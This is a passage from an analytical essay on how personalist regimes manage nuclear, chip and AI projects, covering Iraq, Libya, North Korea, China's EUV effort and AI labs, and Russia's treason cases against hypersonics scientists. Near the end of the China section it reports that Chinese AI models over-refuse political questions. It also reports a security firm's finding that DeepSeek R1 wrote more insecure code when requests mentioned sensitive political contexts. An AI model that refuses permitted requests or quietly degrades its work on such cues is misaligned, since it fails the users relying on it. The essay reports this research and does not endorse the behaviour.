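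Kamel took over the programme in stages. In August 1987 the gaseous diffusion team, led by Mahdi Obeidi, left the atomic energy commission and began reporting directly to Kamel. Albright gives two explanations for the move. Most inspectors believed that Obeidi had quarrelled with Jafar and that his group expected the electromagnetic method to fail. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear official, said that Obeidi had boasted to Kamel that he could enrich uranium in the laboratory, failed when Kamel asked him to prove it, and then accused Jafar of not supporting him. Kamel gained control of nearly all the rest of the programme in late 1988.

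Hymans's account of Kamel's management is the strongest evidence for his theory. Kamel set impossible deadlines, made scientists repeat work that others had finished, and demanded technical changes that made earlier results useless. In 1987 he asked Obeidi how long it would take to get a first centrifuge running. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one year. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first run.

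Braut-Hegghammer's account of Kamel is more mixed. He threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never did. He also ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad. From August 1988 German engineers brought him European centrifuge designs, and his contacts with German arms suppliers gave Obeidi's team access to equipment and expertise. Albright considers this help key to the team's steady progress from 1988 to 1990. The programme was failing before Kamel took it over, and its most promising branch advanced under him.

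Competition between teams did not work for Kamel as it had for the Soviet committee, which could test rival machines of the same kind. The Iraqi teams used different methods on different timetables, and Kamel had no technical training. According to The New York Review of Books, scientists kept him happy with reports he could not understand.

Kamel was also a poor choice because he proved disloyal. He defected in August 1995. Expecting him to reveal what he knew, the Iraqi government gave inspectors more than 500,000 pages of documents it had been hiding.

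### How close Iraq was in 1991

The invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 led to a last attempt at a bomb. Saddam's government ordered scientists to build one weapon within six months, using highly enriched uranium from Iraq's research reactor fuel, which international inspectors checked regularly. In the autumn Kamel told Saddam that they were close to success, which was untrue. When allied bombing stopped the work in mid-January 1991, the scientists were several months behind schedule, and Albright thinks they could not have finished a device before the summer or the end of 1991.

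The regular programme was further from success. The electromagnetic plant at Tarmiya had produced micrograms of enriched uranium, although its target was 15 kilograms a year. The centrifuge team had one machine running on a test stand but would have needed about a thousand to produce 10 kilograms a year. The weapon design was about 120 centimetres across, but the missile Iraq meant to use could only carry a weapon 70 to 80 centimetres across.

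Estimates of how long Iraq still needed to build a bomb varied widely. The Washington Institute reported a range from months to three or four years, partly because inspectors lacked documents and Iraqi officials avoided their questions. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer believes Iraq would probably have had weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Hymans calls it a myth that Iraq was very close, arguing that the program's staff were by then exhausted, cynical and divided.

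Much of this disagreement is about whether the machines would have worked. The shorter estimates assume that Tarmiya would soon have run as planned, but Albright reports that its separators had problems that made this unlikely for many years. The centrifuges were improving quickly, but with German help that might not have lasted. Braut-Hegghammer's date seems possible, but the programme would have needed several more years without a war, an effective embargo or another of Saddam's purges.

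Iraq had enough equipment and people. Davis and Kay estimated that its nuclear program employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and was worth $5–10 billion. After the war, Saddam tried to keep his experts by forbidding them to leave their jobs or the country, and later he also raised their pay. The restrictions kept scientists in Iraq, but the Iraq Survey Group found that their skills decayed because the weapons project had ended in 1991.

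### Libya's unopened crates

Gaddafi's programme lasted more than three times as long as Saddam's and achieved much less. During the 1970s he had dismantled most state institutions in what he called a cultural revolution, hoping to create a "stateless state". This made it harder for anyone to organise a rival government, but it also hindered Gaddafi in setting up the laboratories his nuclear programme needed.

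Libya had too few scientists and could not train enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent teachers to give courses in nuclear physics and engineering, but stopped because nobody attended. Some laboratory staff stayed away from work because of the commute, and others took second jobs because their pay was poor. The regime could hardly dismiss them because it had nobody to replace them. It hired many foreigners, especially Egyptians. Some of them went on strike during Libya's brief war with Egypt in 1977 and apparently won better conditions. Scientists worked on centrifuges throughout the 1980s without producing anything useful.

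Buying equipment did not help Libya much. Telephones, photocopiers and expensive instruments broke down, and nobody knew how to repair them. Staff left other instruments in their boxes because they feared the unsteady electricity supply would damage them. The cooling pipes of a Soviet reactor filled with sand because the Libyans could not filter the water.

Gaddafi also tried to buy a finished weapon from China. When this failed, he turned in the late 1990s to A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology on the black market. Khan supplied centrifuges and the plans for a tested Chinese bomb, supposedly as a package that took little expertise to use. A 2005 US government report, which Hymans quotes, found that Libya could not "put them together and make them work". Inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

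The Libyan authorities nevertheless believed at one point that they were five years from a bomb, according to the VCDNP (2017), a research centre in Vienna that held a seminar on Braut-Hegghammer's book. In December 2003 Gaddafi renounced the programme, which had never worked, as part of an effort to repair relations with the United States and Britain. In exchange he got diplomatic recognition, which he badly wanted.

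Libya does not fit Hymans's account of overbearing management well, because its scientists had a great deal of freedom and could even skip work. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer both blame weak institutions, but Hymans thinks these let rulers interfere too much, while Braut-Hegghammer thinks they leave rulers unable to do enough. Her explanation fits Libya better and also covers Iraq before 1987. His fits Iraq during the short period when Kamel was pressing for results.

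### North Korea's arsenal

North Korea is the hardest case for the argument that personalist rule ruins complex projects. Three generations of the Kim family have ruled it, their subordinates have no legal protection from them, and the country is poor. Hymans dates the start of its weapons project to 1980. US intelligence agencies believed that it had one or two bombs by the 1990s, but its first test, in October 2006, largely failed. Hymans wrote in *Botching the Bomb* that the second test, in 2009, did not work properly either. His book counts the same test as minimally successful, which means the project took 29 years, longer than any other successful one.

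Bad management does not explain all of those years, because North Korea kept its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon shut from 1994 to 2002 under an agreement with the United States. Even without those eight years, its project would have taken longer than any other successful one.

Hymans's theory did worse at predicting what North Korea would do next. In the 2013 roundtable, Kampani called the country "hugely unsuccessful" at building reliable warheads and long-range missiles. Hymans endorsed the view that outsiders could stay sceptical about whether it would improve or enlarge its arsenal in the near term. North Korea had tested a third nuclear device that February, and it tested two more in 2016 and a sixth in September 2017. Most estimates put the sixth at well over 100 kilotons, several times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. North Korea also flew missiles with intercontinental range that year.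 The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that in January 2025 the country had about 50 warheads and enough material for up to 40 more.

Outsiders know much more about North Korea's weapons than about the people who built them. Foreign seismometers record the explosions and radar tracks the missiles, but information on the scientists comes mostly from state media, defectors and a few visitors. Many of the first generation of scientists trained in the Soviet Union, including at the international nuclear institute at Dubna, which North Korea helped to found in 1956. Later scientists trained mainly at home, at universities such as Kim Il Sung University and the Kim Chaek University of Technology. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, visited Yongbyon several times between 2004 and 2010 and thought its staff competent. On his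 last visit they showed him a new centrifuge hall and said it held 2,000 machines.

The rewards are the best documented part of these scientists' lives because the regime publicizes them. Kim Jong Un, who succeeded his father in December 2011, has built apartment blocks for scientists in Pyongyang and honored them with medals and banquets, including a celebration after the 2017 test. Photographs from the month of the test show him with Ri Hong Sop, the head of the country's Nuclear Weapons Institute. Ri had directed Yongbyon under Kim's father, so at least one senior specialist's career continued after a change of ruler.

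There is much less evidence about how North Korea monitors its weapons scientists. Political screening, informers and travel restrictions are common there, and defectors report that they also apply to people at nuclear sites. But few defectors worked on weapons, and state media would not show a scientist whom the police had arrested. Nobody outside the country can say whether project leaders overrule the police to hire a gifted physicist with politically suspect relatives, as Soviet managers did, or how often they punish failure.

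Closed borders may have helped North Korea keep the people it trained. In Yugoslavia, according to Hymans, foreign programmes for peaceful nuclear research gave scientists a route to jobs abroad, and when President Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, too few able people were left to build it. North Korean scientists have almost no chance of working elsewhere, and unlike Saddam's experts after 1991, they have had weapons work to do.

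Stalin's success is a problem for Hymans too. He argues that Soviet communism was a variant of the western European bureaucratic state and, following the historian David Holloway, that Soviet physicists kept their autonomy inside the project. The physicists had some autonomy, but administrators made the main decisions, and the government relied heavily on prizes and threats. If greed and fear were enough to ruin a nuclear project, they should have ruined Stalin's. It probably mattered more that Beria usually followed a threat with extra staff and time, whereas Kamel responded to a genuine difficulty by setting a 45-day deadline.

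### Time, threat and the ruler's knowledge

More time helps a nuclear project only if its staff are learning. North Korea took 29 years to carry out its first successful test, while Libya made no real progress in 33. Iraq is harder to judge because war interrupted its project after nine years. China needed nine years to get a bomb and Pakistan eighteen, so Iraq's lack of a bomb by 1991 was not in itself unusual.

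All three rulers also faced serious foreign threats. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s, and Israel destroyed one of its reactors. The United States bombed Libya in 1986. North Korea has prepared for war with the United States since the 1950s. These threats gave each ruler a reason to want nuclear weapons, but they do not explain why only North Korea built them.

How a ruler responded to danger may matter more. Braut-Hegghammer argues that neither Saddam nor Gaddafi made the bomb his main priority, and that their interest rose and fell as wars and domestic opponents distracted them. Stalin put his project first even though the economy was ruined, and the Kims continued theirs through a famine in the 1990s. Hymans objects that this reverses cause and effect, because leaders lose interest when a project is going badly. He adds that French prime ministers got a bomb without much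 enthusiasm for it. The French state could continue the work without their attention, but a ruler's attention is harder to replace in a personalist regime, where officials take little initiative.

State capacity, meaning the ability to plan, carry out and review complicated work, clearly separates Libya from the others. It may also explain the success of North Korea, whose rulers kept a Soviet-style party, army and arms industry instead of dismantling such institutions as Gaddafi did. But this explanation risks being circular, because the weapons are part of the evidence for North Korea's capacity. Hymans has a similar problem. He admits that the index of government capacity in his book is very crude, and his better measurements depend on judging each country's history case by case.

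Foreign designs sped up good teams, as they had in the Soviet project, but did little for bad ones. Khan sold technology to both Libya and North Korea, but only North Korea made use of it. A ruler who imports experts instead of designs may be unable to tell a competent one from a fraud. Juan Perón of Argentina put an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, in charge of his nuclear programme, and in 1951 announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. Perón learned that the claim was false only when it was ridiculed abroad.

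Kampani's sharpest question to Hymans is why Saddam's Iraq succeeded with ballistic missiles and chemical weapons but failed with nuclear weapons. All three programs had the same ruler and state, so neither greed and fear nor weak institutions can fully explain the difference. The main reason is probably that missiles and chemical weapons are easier to make. They also give quicker results that a ruler can judge for himself. Saddam could see whether a missile flew, but he had to rely on people who feared him to tell him whether an enrichment plant worked.

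North Korea's missile programme had the same advantage, because the ruler could easily see whether a launch had worked. In April 2012 the regime invited foreign journalists to see a satellite launch, and the rocket broke up soon after take-off. State media admitted the failure within hours, and in December the country put a satellite into orbit. The engineers evidently got another chance after a failure that nobody could hide from Kim Jong Un. Progress in making plutonium and enriched uranium is much harder for a ruler to see, and it is still unknown how the Kims checked it in the decades before the first nuclear test.

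## China's secret chip project and its private AI laboratories

A secret Chinese project under party control is trying to copy the machine that prints the world's best chips. Private companies that compete for staff and customers have built most of the country's leading AI models, but they are short of the chips that the project is meant to make possible.

### What the Shenzhen machine is for

A chipmaker prints circuits by projecting a pattern onto a silicon wafer with light. The smallest detail it can print in one exposure is roughly

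d = kλ/NA,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather, and k depends on the process and is about 0.3 in a good factory. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an NA of 1.35, so d is about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres. Their usual NA is only 0.33, but d still falls to about 12 nanometres.

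Finer circuits let an AI chip do more calculations with the same electricity. A factory without EUV machines can expose the same layer several times to print finer details, but each extra exposure adds cost and ruins some chips. China can therefore make AI chips with DUV machines, but fewer and weaker ones.

Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, at about $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. The United States began pressing the Dutch government to block such sales in 2018. According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not yet made a working chip. The Chinese government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people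 close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its machines did not produce commercial chips until 2019.

Most of this account comes from two people who spoke anonymously. The party-aligned Global Times attacked Reuters for relying on unnamed sources but, as Asia Times points out, did not deny that the laboratory exists. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China is developing its own EUV technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). His confirmation makes the project's aim fairly certain, but details of how it treats its staff still depend on Reuters' sources.

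### Bonuses and false names

The project is part of a national chip strategy. According to state media, the strategy is run by Ding Xuexiang, a confidant of Xi Jinping who heads the party's Central Science and Technology Commission. The electronics company Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers in companies and state institutes, and its chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress. Huawei wants the chips for its own products, so it has more reason than a ministry to reject a machine that does not work. But if the leaders hear about progress mainly from Ren, they depend on the coordinator's own account, as Stalin depended on Beria's.

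In 2019 China began an aggressive drive to recruit semiconductor experts working abroad. It offered signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), along with subsidies for buying a home. The Shenzhen team included recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, who knew the technology and had few professional ties to constrain them. One veteran engineer was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name along with his bonus. At work he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases, and managers told him to call them by those names.

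Recruiters also seem to have set aside Chinese law for people they needed. China prohibits dual citizenship, but two people told Reuters that some recruits who had become citizens of other countries received Chinese passports and kept their foreign ones. Similarly, when Soviet managers wanted a particular physicist, they overlooked arrests in the physicist's family.

Junior staff work under closer watch. About 100 recent graduates take apart and rebuild components from EUV and DUV machines while a camera films each desk, and those who reassemble a part successfully get a bonus. Huawei employees on chip teams often sleep at work and may not go home during the week. Managers keep each team from knowing what the others are doing. This protects the secret, but engineers who cannot share what they learn may repeat one another's mistakes. Critics of Iraq's nuclear programme blamed its chief scientist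 for similar restrictions.

Some related research is public and competitive. Asia Times describes two teams working on EUV light sources by different methods. Zhao Yongpeng leads one in Harbin, and Lin Nan, who left ASML in 2021 for a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shanghai, leads the other. ASML makes EUV light by firing lasers at drops of molten tin. Lin's team reported turning 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with a commercial standard of 5.5%. Reuters counts Lin among the experts China recruited, but Asia Times found no public evidence linking him to the Shenzhen laboratory. He also publishes papers and patents under his own name, which would be unusual for a member of a project that gives its engineers aliases.

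### The project in late 2026

The prototype had still produced no chips in August 2026, according to James (2026) in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Other Chinese work also suggests that much remains to be done. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put it three to five years from mass production. It produces 15 watts, compared with about 100 for the Harbin team's source and nearly 600 for ASML's. A weak source exposes wafers too slowly for a factory to make money. However, the start-up's result may reveal little about the machine in Shenzhen.

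Optics may be even harder. The prototype lagged behind ASML's machines largely because its builders could not get mirrors like those made by the German company Zeiss. They also used parts from second-hand ASML machines. China has not fully replaced foreign optics in the older DUV technology either. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that the leading Chinese DUV machine contains lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. James puts Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

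*China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) cites experts who doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. This does not strictly contradict the 2030 target, because a prototype that makes some working chips is a much lower standard than a machine a factory can run at a profit. One of the experts, Ahn Jin-ho, said China had announced a DUV machine a few years earlier, but he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Another, Kim Hyung-joon, said state-backed projects are under pressure to show results and that publicity can attract funding.

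The difference between a prototype and a product matters more for an EUV machine than it did for the bomb. Soviet physicists needed their copy of the American design to explode once, whereas an EUV machine has to print almost identical patterns every day for years, using mirrors and lasers that no single laboratory can make. A leader who learns that the prototype produces light still knows little about when he will have chips.

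### Companies that compete in public

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese AI laboratory, in 2023, and his hedge fund paid for its chips and research. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower cost. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the release surprised investors so much that American technology shares lost $1 trillion. Gul argues that China's strength is its dozens of developers, with different ones prominent at different times.

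The lead among China's private AI laboratories has changed hands, and no official had to choose in 2023 which of them to support. In June 2026 Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, topped a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model carries out programming tasks largely on its own. In July Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, considered it probably the most capable Chinese model.

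Many of China's private AI laboratories also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and test the models. Chinese leaders can therefore learn how good a model is from foreign programmers, who have no reason to fear them. Saddam Hussein had no such check on his enrichment scientists. Customers are another check. According to *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), some Chinese models cost as little as a seventeenth of the price of comparable American models.

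The state still contributed a great deal. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, and Chinese universities trained most of the people the laboratories hire. A 2025 Hoover Institution study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. DeepSeek therefore depended much less on experience abroad than the Shenzhen project, whose sources said that copying ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without former ASML engineers.

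DeepSeek also happened to start when the government was being permissive. Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, say that Chinese leaders tighten control over AI when the economy and Chinese technology look strong, and loosen it when they feel vulnerable. The government cracked down on technology companies from 2020, then relaxed after growth slowed and the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. On this account, the laboratories' success would lead the government to tighten control again.

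### Passports, families and foreign money

China tightened its controls on AI companies in 2025 and 2026. It has published some of the measures, but others are known only from anonymous sources in news reports.

| Measure | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security" | In force from 15 September 2026 | Published State Council rules |
| Export controls on 23 AI-related technologies | Proposed in October 2026 | Published proposal |
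| DeepSeek staff hand over their passports | From March 2025 | Press reports |
| Top researchers at other private AI firms asked for theirs | 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Families of some AI and chip executives need approval to travel | September 2026 | Unnamed sources |

*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (AFP, 2026) reports that the State Council rules allow China to stop people from leaving if they break its regulations on importing and exporting technology. Those who commit offences abroad can be barred from leaving for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials could easily stretch such terms, and that only actual cases will show outsiders how far. The rules do not order AI companies to collect passports.

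That practice appears to be informal. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* relays a Bloomberg report that employers justify it by saying their researchers might know state or commercial secrets, and present it sometimes as company policy and sometimes as official guidance. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain executives now needed Beijing's permission even for short trips. Both reports rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so the second does not independently confirm the first. But they are more believable now that the government has openly claimed the power to stop people from leaving the country to protect technological security.

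Beijing places similar limits on investment and AI models. In April 2026, officials told Moonshot, ByteDance and other leading firms to refuse American investment unless they had clearance, according to The Next Web. Beijing also made Meta give up its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company. Bloomberg reports that the deal had increased officials' fear of losing technology and talent. The Manus sale may therefore have contributed as much to the tighter limits as the confidence that Singer and Sheehan describe.

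Beijing still allows the companies to serve foreign markets. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. An account affiliated with state television said the proposed controls would cover the transfer of the underlying technology, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites and apps.

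A researcher already at DeepSeek who loses his passport can no longer leave for a foreign employer, and in Zakharov's model this should make him more loyal. He can still move to another Chinese company, a choice that a bomb designer in a closed Soviet city did not have. Luo Fuli, who had worked on one of DeepSeek's earlier models, went on to lead a model team at the phone maker Xiaomi. Competition between Chinese firms therefore keeps wages high and gives managers a reason to treat researchers well, even when those researchers cannot leave the country.

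The effect of the travel controls on people who have not yet joined is less favourable to the state. A gifted graduate can foresee that he will lose his freedom to travel if he succeeds at a leading laboratory, and that his family will perhaps lose theirs. Bloomberg suggests that people with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. The best graduates have the most offers abroad, so the controls could drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. They could also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home, and the Shenzhen project needs such people more than DeepSeek does.

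Nobody has yet measured these losses. The Next Web cites an 89% fall since 2017 in AI talent moving to the United States, which suggests that the most obvious alternative had already become less attractive or harder to reach. The controls will also become harder to enforce as they spread from a few DeepSeek employees to several thousand researchers.

### How far behind the American frontier

In September 2026, Western experts usually estimated that the best Chinese models were about six months behind the best American ones (Volz and Metz 2026, *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*). The CNAS report gives a range of three to twelve months.

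Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index and uses it to measure how long Chinese models take to match American ones. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.0 in March 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 four months later. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. Each score is uncertain by two or three points, so an individual lag could easily be wrong by some months. In a separate comparison for 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models with published weights, from any country, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

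Comparisons of test scores make China's AI gap with the US look smaller. Stanford University's AI Index, summarised by Caixin Global (2026), put it at 2.7% in April 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence found 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily, a state newspaper, gave about 3% in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford's April figure was lower. The percentages evidently depend on the tests and can't be converted into months.

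The gap can also be large in a particular skill even when it is small on average. When British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks in July, it scored 32.2% overall, while top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the tests, which included turning a known software flaw into a complete attack. Moonshot had claimed that its model was comparable to the best American ones.

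The gap may now be growing. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) forecasts that it could reach nine months.

### Chips, money and copying

Lack of chips is the best-supported explanation for the gap. American laboratories have plentiful Nvidia chips, while Chinese ones have had to economise or rent computing power in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 an American rule has also required licences for these rentals. Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Companies have an interest in blaming American rules for their delays, but these estimates came from anonymous sources, and publicity about delays does little to help Moonshot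 win customers.

Money probably matters as well, partly because it buys chips. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion, according to Stanford's index. Private investment figures understate China's effort because they omit much of the state's spending. But the state has not funded every company equally, and Chinese companies are now largely cut off from American investors.

Distillation, a form of copying in which a developer trains a model on answers generated by a more capable one, helps explain why the gap is not wider. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have since made this harder. One person told Reuters that Zhipu missed its planned November 2026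 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of these safeguards.

Distillation must matter, since better safeguards held up a flagship model. But Zhipu also released a smaller model that month and said a new design let it match models about three or four times its size. If that is right, Zhipu's engineers can make up some of the loss themselves. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer distinguish capabilities that China has developed at home from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. A laboratory that relies on derived capabilities can follow closely without being able to take the lead. Samm Sacks, a China specialist, called the gap "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), and it may easily widen or narrow.

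### Political interference and model quality

Travel controls cannot explain the original gap, because Chinese models were already behind in 2023. Pressure to use Chinese chips may have widened it. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, from unnamed sources, that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that technical failures delayed the release and forced the company to return to Nvidia's. If the report is right, the government slowed China's best AI company by seeking independence in chips.

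Censorship makes Chinese models worse on political subjects. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu compared Chinese and foreign models on questions about Chinese politics and found that the Chinese ones refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. Officials evidently know that models can refuse too often. A Chinese technical standard from 2024 asks developers to show that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

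There is little sign that censorship has damaged models' mathematics or general reasoning. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on about 300 censored topics, and reported that its scores in mathematics and reasoning stayed about the same. If censorship had been suppressing R1's general ability, removing it should have raised those scores. The test is not conclusive, because later retraining cannot supply everything the model may have failed to learn from censored data in its original training, and Perplexity was promoting its own version.

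In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote seriously insecure code more often when a request included politically sensitive details irrelevant to the programming. The rate was 19% without such details and about 27% when the request mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike also tested Western models for comparison. It thought the effect was probably an accidental result of political training rather than deliberate sabotage, but could not confirm this because it could not see how DeepSeek had trained R1.

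## Russian hypersonics researchers and Emirati AI institutes

China has taken passports from some of its AI researchers to keep them in the country. Russia has imprisoned several of its hypersonics researchers, while the United Arab Emirates has built AI institutes with foreigners who are free to leave.

### The Novosibirsk treason cases

Hypersonic weapons fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can be very hard to shoot down. Russia has fired them at Ukraine, and as the journalist Mark Trevelyan notes, Vladimir Putin has boasted that Russia leads the world in making them. The Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics (ITAM) in Novosibirsk studies how air flows around objects at such speeds. In 2022 and 2023 the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, arrested three of its leading scientists and two other Siberian physicists for treason. The details in the table come from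 *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026) by T-invariant, an independent outlet that covers Russian science.

| Scientist | Position | Arrest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatoly Maslov | Chief researcher, ITAM | June 2022, aged 75 | 14 years, May 2024 |
| Dmitry Kolker | Laser physicist, Novosibirsk | June 2022, aged 54 | Died of cancer within days |
| Alexander Shiplyuk | Director, ITAM | August 2022, aged 55 | 15 years, September 2024 |
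| Valery Zvegintsev | Laboratory founder, ITAM | April 2023, aged 79 | 12.5 years, May 2026 |
| Vladislav Galkin | Associate professor, Tomsk | 2023, aged 68 | 12.5 years, May 2026 |

T-invariant counts eleven physicists in such cases since 2015, three of whom have died.

Prosecutors accused the three ITAM scientists of revealing secrets in conference talks and publications in China and Iran, according to T-invariant's *Hypersound silence*. Shiplyuk answered that the information was publicly available online. His colleagues wrote in an open letter that expert committees had checked the material several times and found nothing classified, according to Meduza's *Open letter reveals fourth Novosibirsk scientist hit with treason charges* (2023). Outsiders cannot test either account because the courts heard the cases in secret. Cooperation affected the sentences. Alexander Kuranov, who headed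 a research institute in St Petersburg, received seven years, although the legal minimum for treason is twelve. He had reportedly testified against Maslov, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Hypersonic Flight Scientist Jailed 15 Years for Treason* (2024). Shiplyuk reportedly refused a plea deal.

ITAM's staff published their open letter on the institute's website in May 2023, after Zvegintsev's arrest. They said that the state judged their work largely by how widely they presented it in journals and at conferences, but that any paper or talk could now lead to a treason charge. "We simply do not understand how to continue doing our job," they wrote. The Kremlin's spokesman replied that the security services were doing their work and that the accusations were very serious. The letter later disappeared from the website.

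Young researchers from several Novosibirsk institutes also met the regional FSB to ask what they could safely do. According to T-invariant, the answer was roughly "Just work well and don't do anything bad."

### When loyalty does not protect a scientist

Threats keep people loyal only if loyal people can expect to escape punishment. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a researcher who sells secrets has a 10% chance of a 15-year sentence, while an honest one has a 1% chance. On average, the honest researcher then serves 0.15 years in prison, 1.35 fewer than the one who sells secrets. If investigators start prosecuting ordinary publications and the honest researcher's risk rises to 8%, he serves an average of 1.2 years, only 0.3 fewer. Indiscriminate prosecution can therefore drive people out of a field while doing less to deter spies.

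Some researchers seem to be leaving. An earlier letter from ITAM, quoted in JURIST's *Scientist in Russia hypersonic missile program jailed, accused of treason* (2022), warned of an "unprecedented outflow" of young scientists. One ITAM employee told T-invariant that three young colleagues had left after the arrests, and Shiplyuk's son left the institute for the IT industry. This evidence is thin because the letter's signatories were defending a colleague and the employee was anonymous.

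Nobody has yet shown that the arrests have harmed Russia's missiles. A week after Zvegintsev's sentence, officials told Putin that a test of Sarmat, an intercontinental missile that can carry hypersonic gliders, had succeeded. But engineers designed these weapons years ago, so any damage from losing researchers now would probably appear in the next generation of missiles.

### Why nobody restrained the FSB

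Unlike Stalin's physicists, who worked for a man who controlled the secret police, ITAM's scientists had no comparable protector. The Siberian branch of the Academy of Sciences helped arrange the young researchers' meeting with the FSB but could not get them a clear rule. There is no public evidence that the defence ministry or the missile designers tried to stop the prosecutions, so they may have been unable to help or not cared enough to try.

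The FSB's incentives may help explain the prosecutions. The physicist Andrey Tsaturyan told T-invariant that investigators were earning promotions from these cases, and the human rights lawyer Ivan Pavlov thinks investigators picked elderly scientists because they were easy to pressure. An ITAM researcher said the Soviet KGB, unlike the FSB, had tried to prevent leaks. All three are critics of the prosecutions, but the ages of the accused fit Pavlov's explanation.

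The scientists may also have been easier to give up because their work was remote from any particular weapon. Tsaturyan describes Shiplyuk's most cited papers as fundamental science, on topics such as the stability of the thin layer of air next to a moving surface. Losing him would not noticeably affect the supply of missiles this year. This does not explain every case, since Vladimir Lapygin, the first of the eleven, had worked on Soviet and Russian missiles for decades.

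Putin's government has not used the prisoners' skills either. Shiplyuk works in a prison sewing shop in the far north and has no access to specialist literature. He has asked the authorities to set up secret research centres like the Soviet *sharashkas*, laboratories where imprisoned scientists and engineers worked for the state. Several leading members of the Academy have proposed the same thing, without result.

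The courts have shown slight signs of hesitation. Zvegintsev and Galkin were allowed to remain under house arrest after they were sentenced, which Pavlov found astonishing. Their appeal opened on 29 October 2026, and the judges soon adjourned it so that Galkin could have a medical examination, according to Kommersant (2026). But new cases have continued. In July a judge ordered the detention of a space researcher on treason allegations (The Moscow Times, *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations*, 2026).

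### Russia's AI companies

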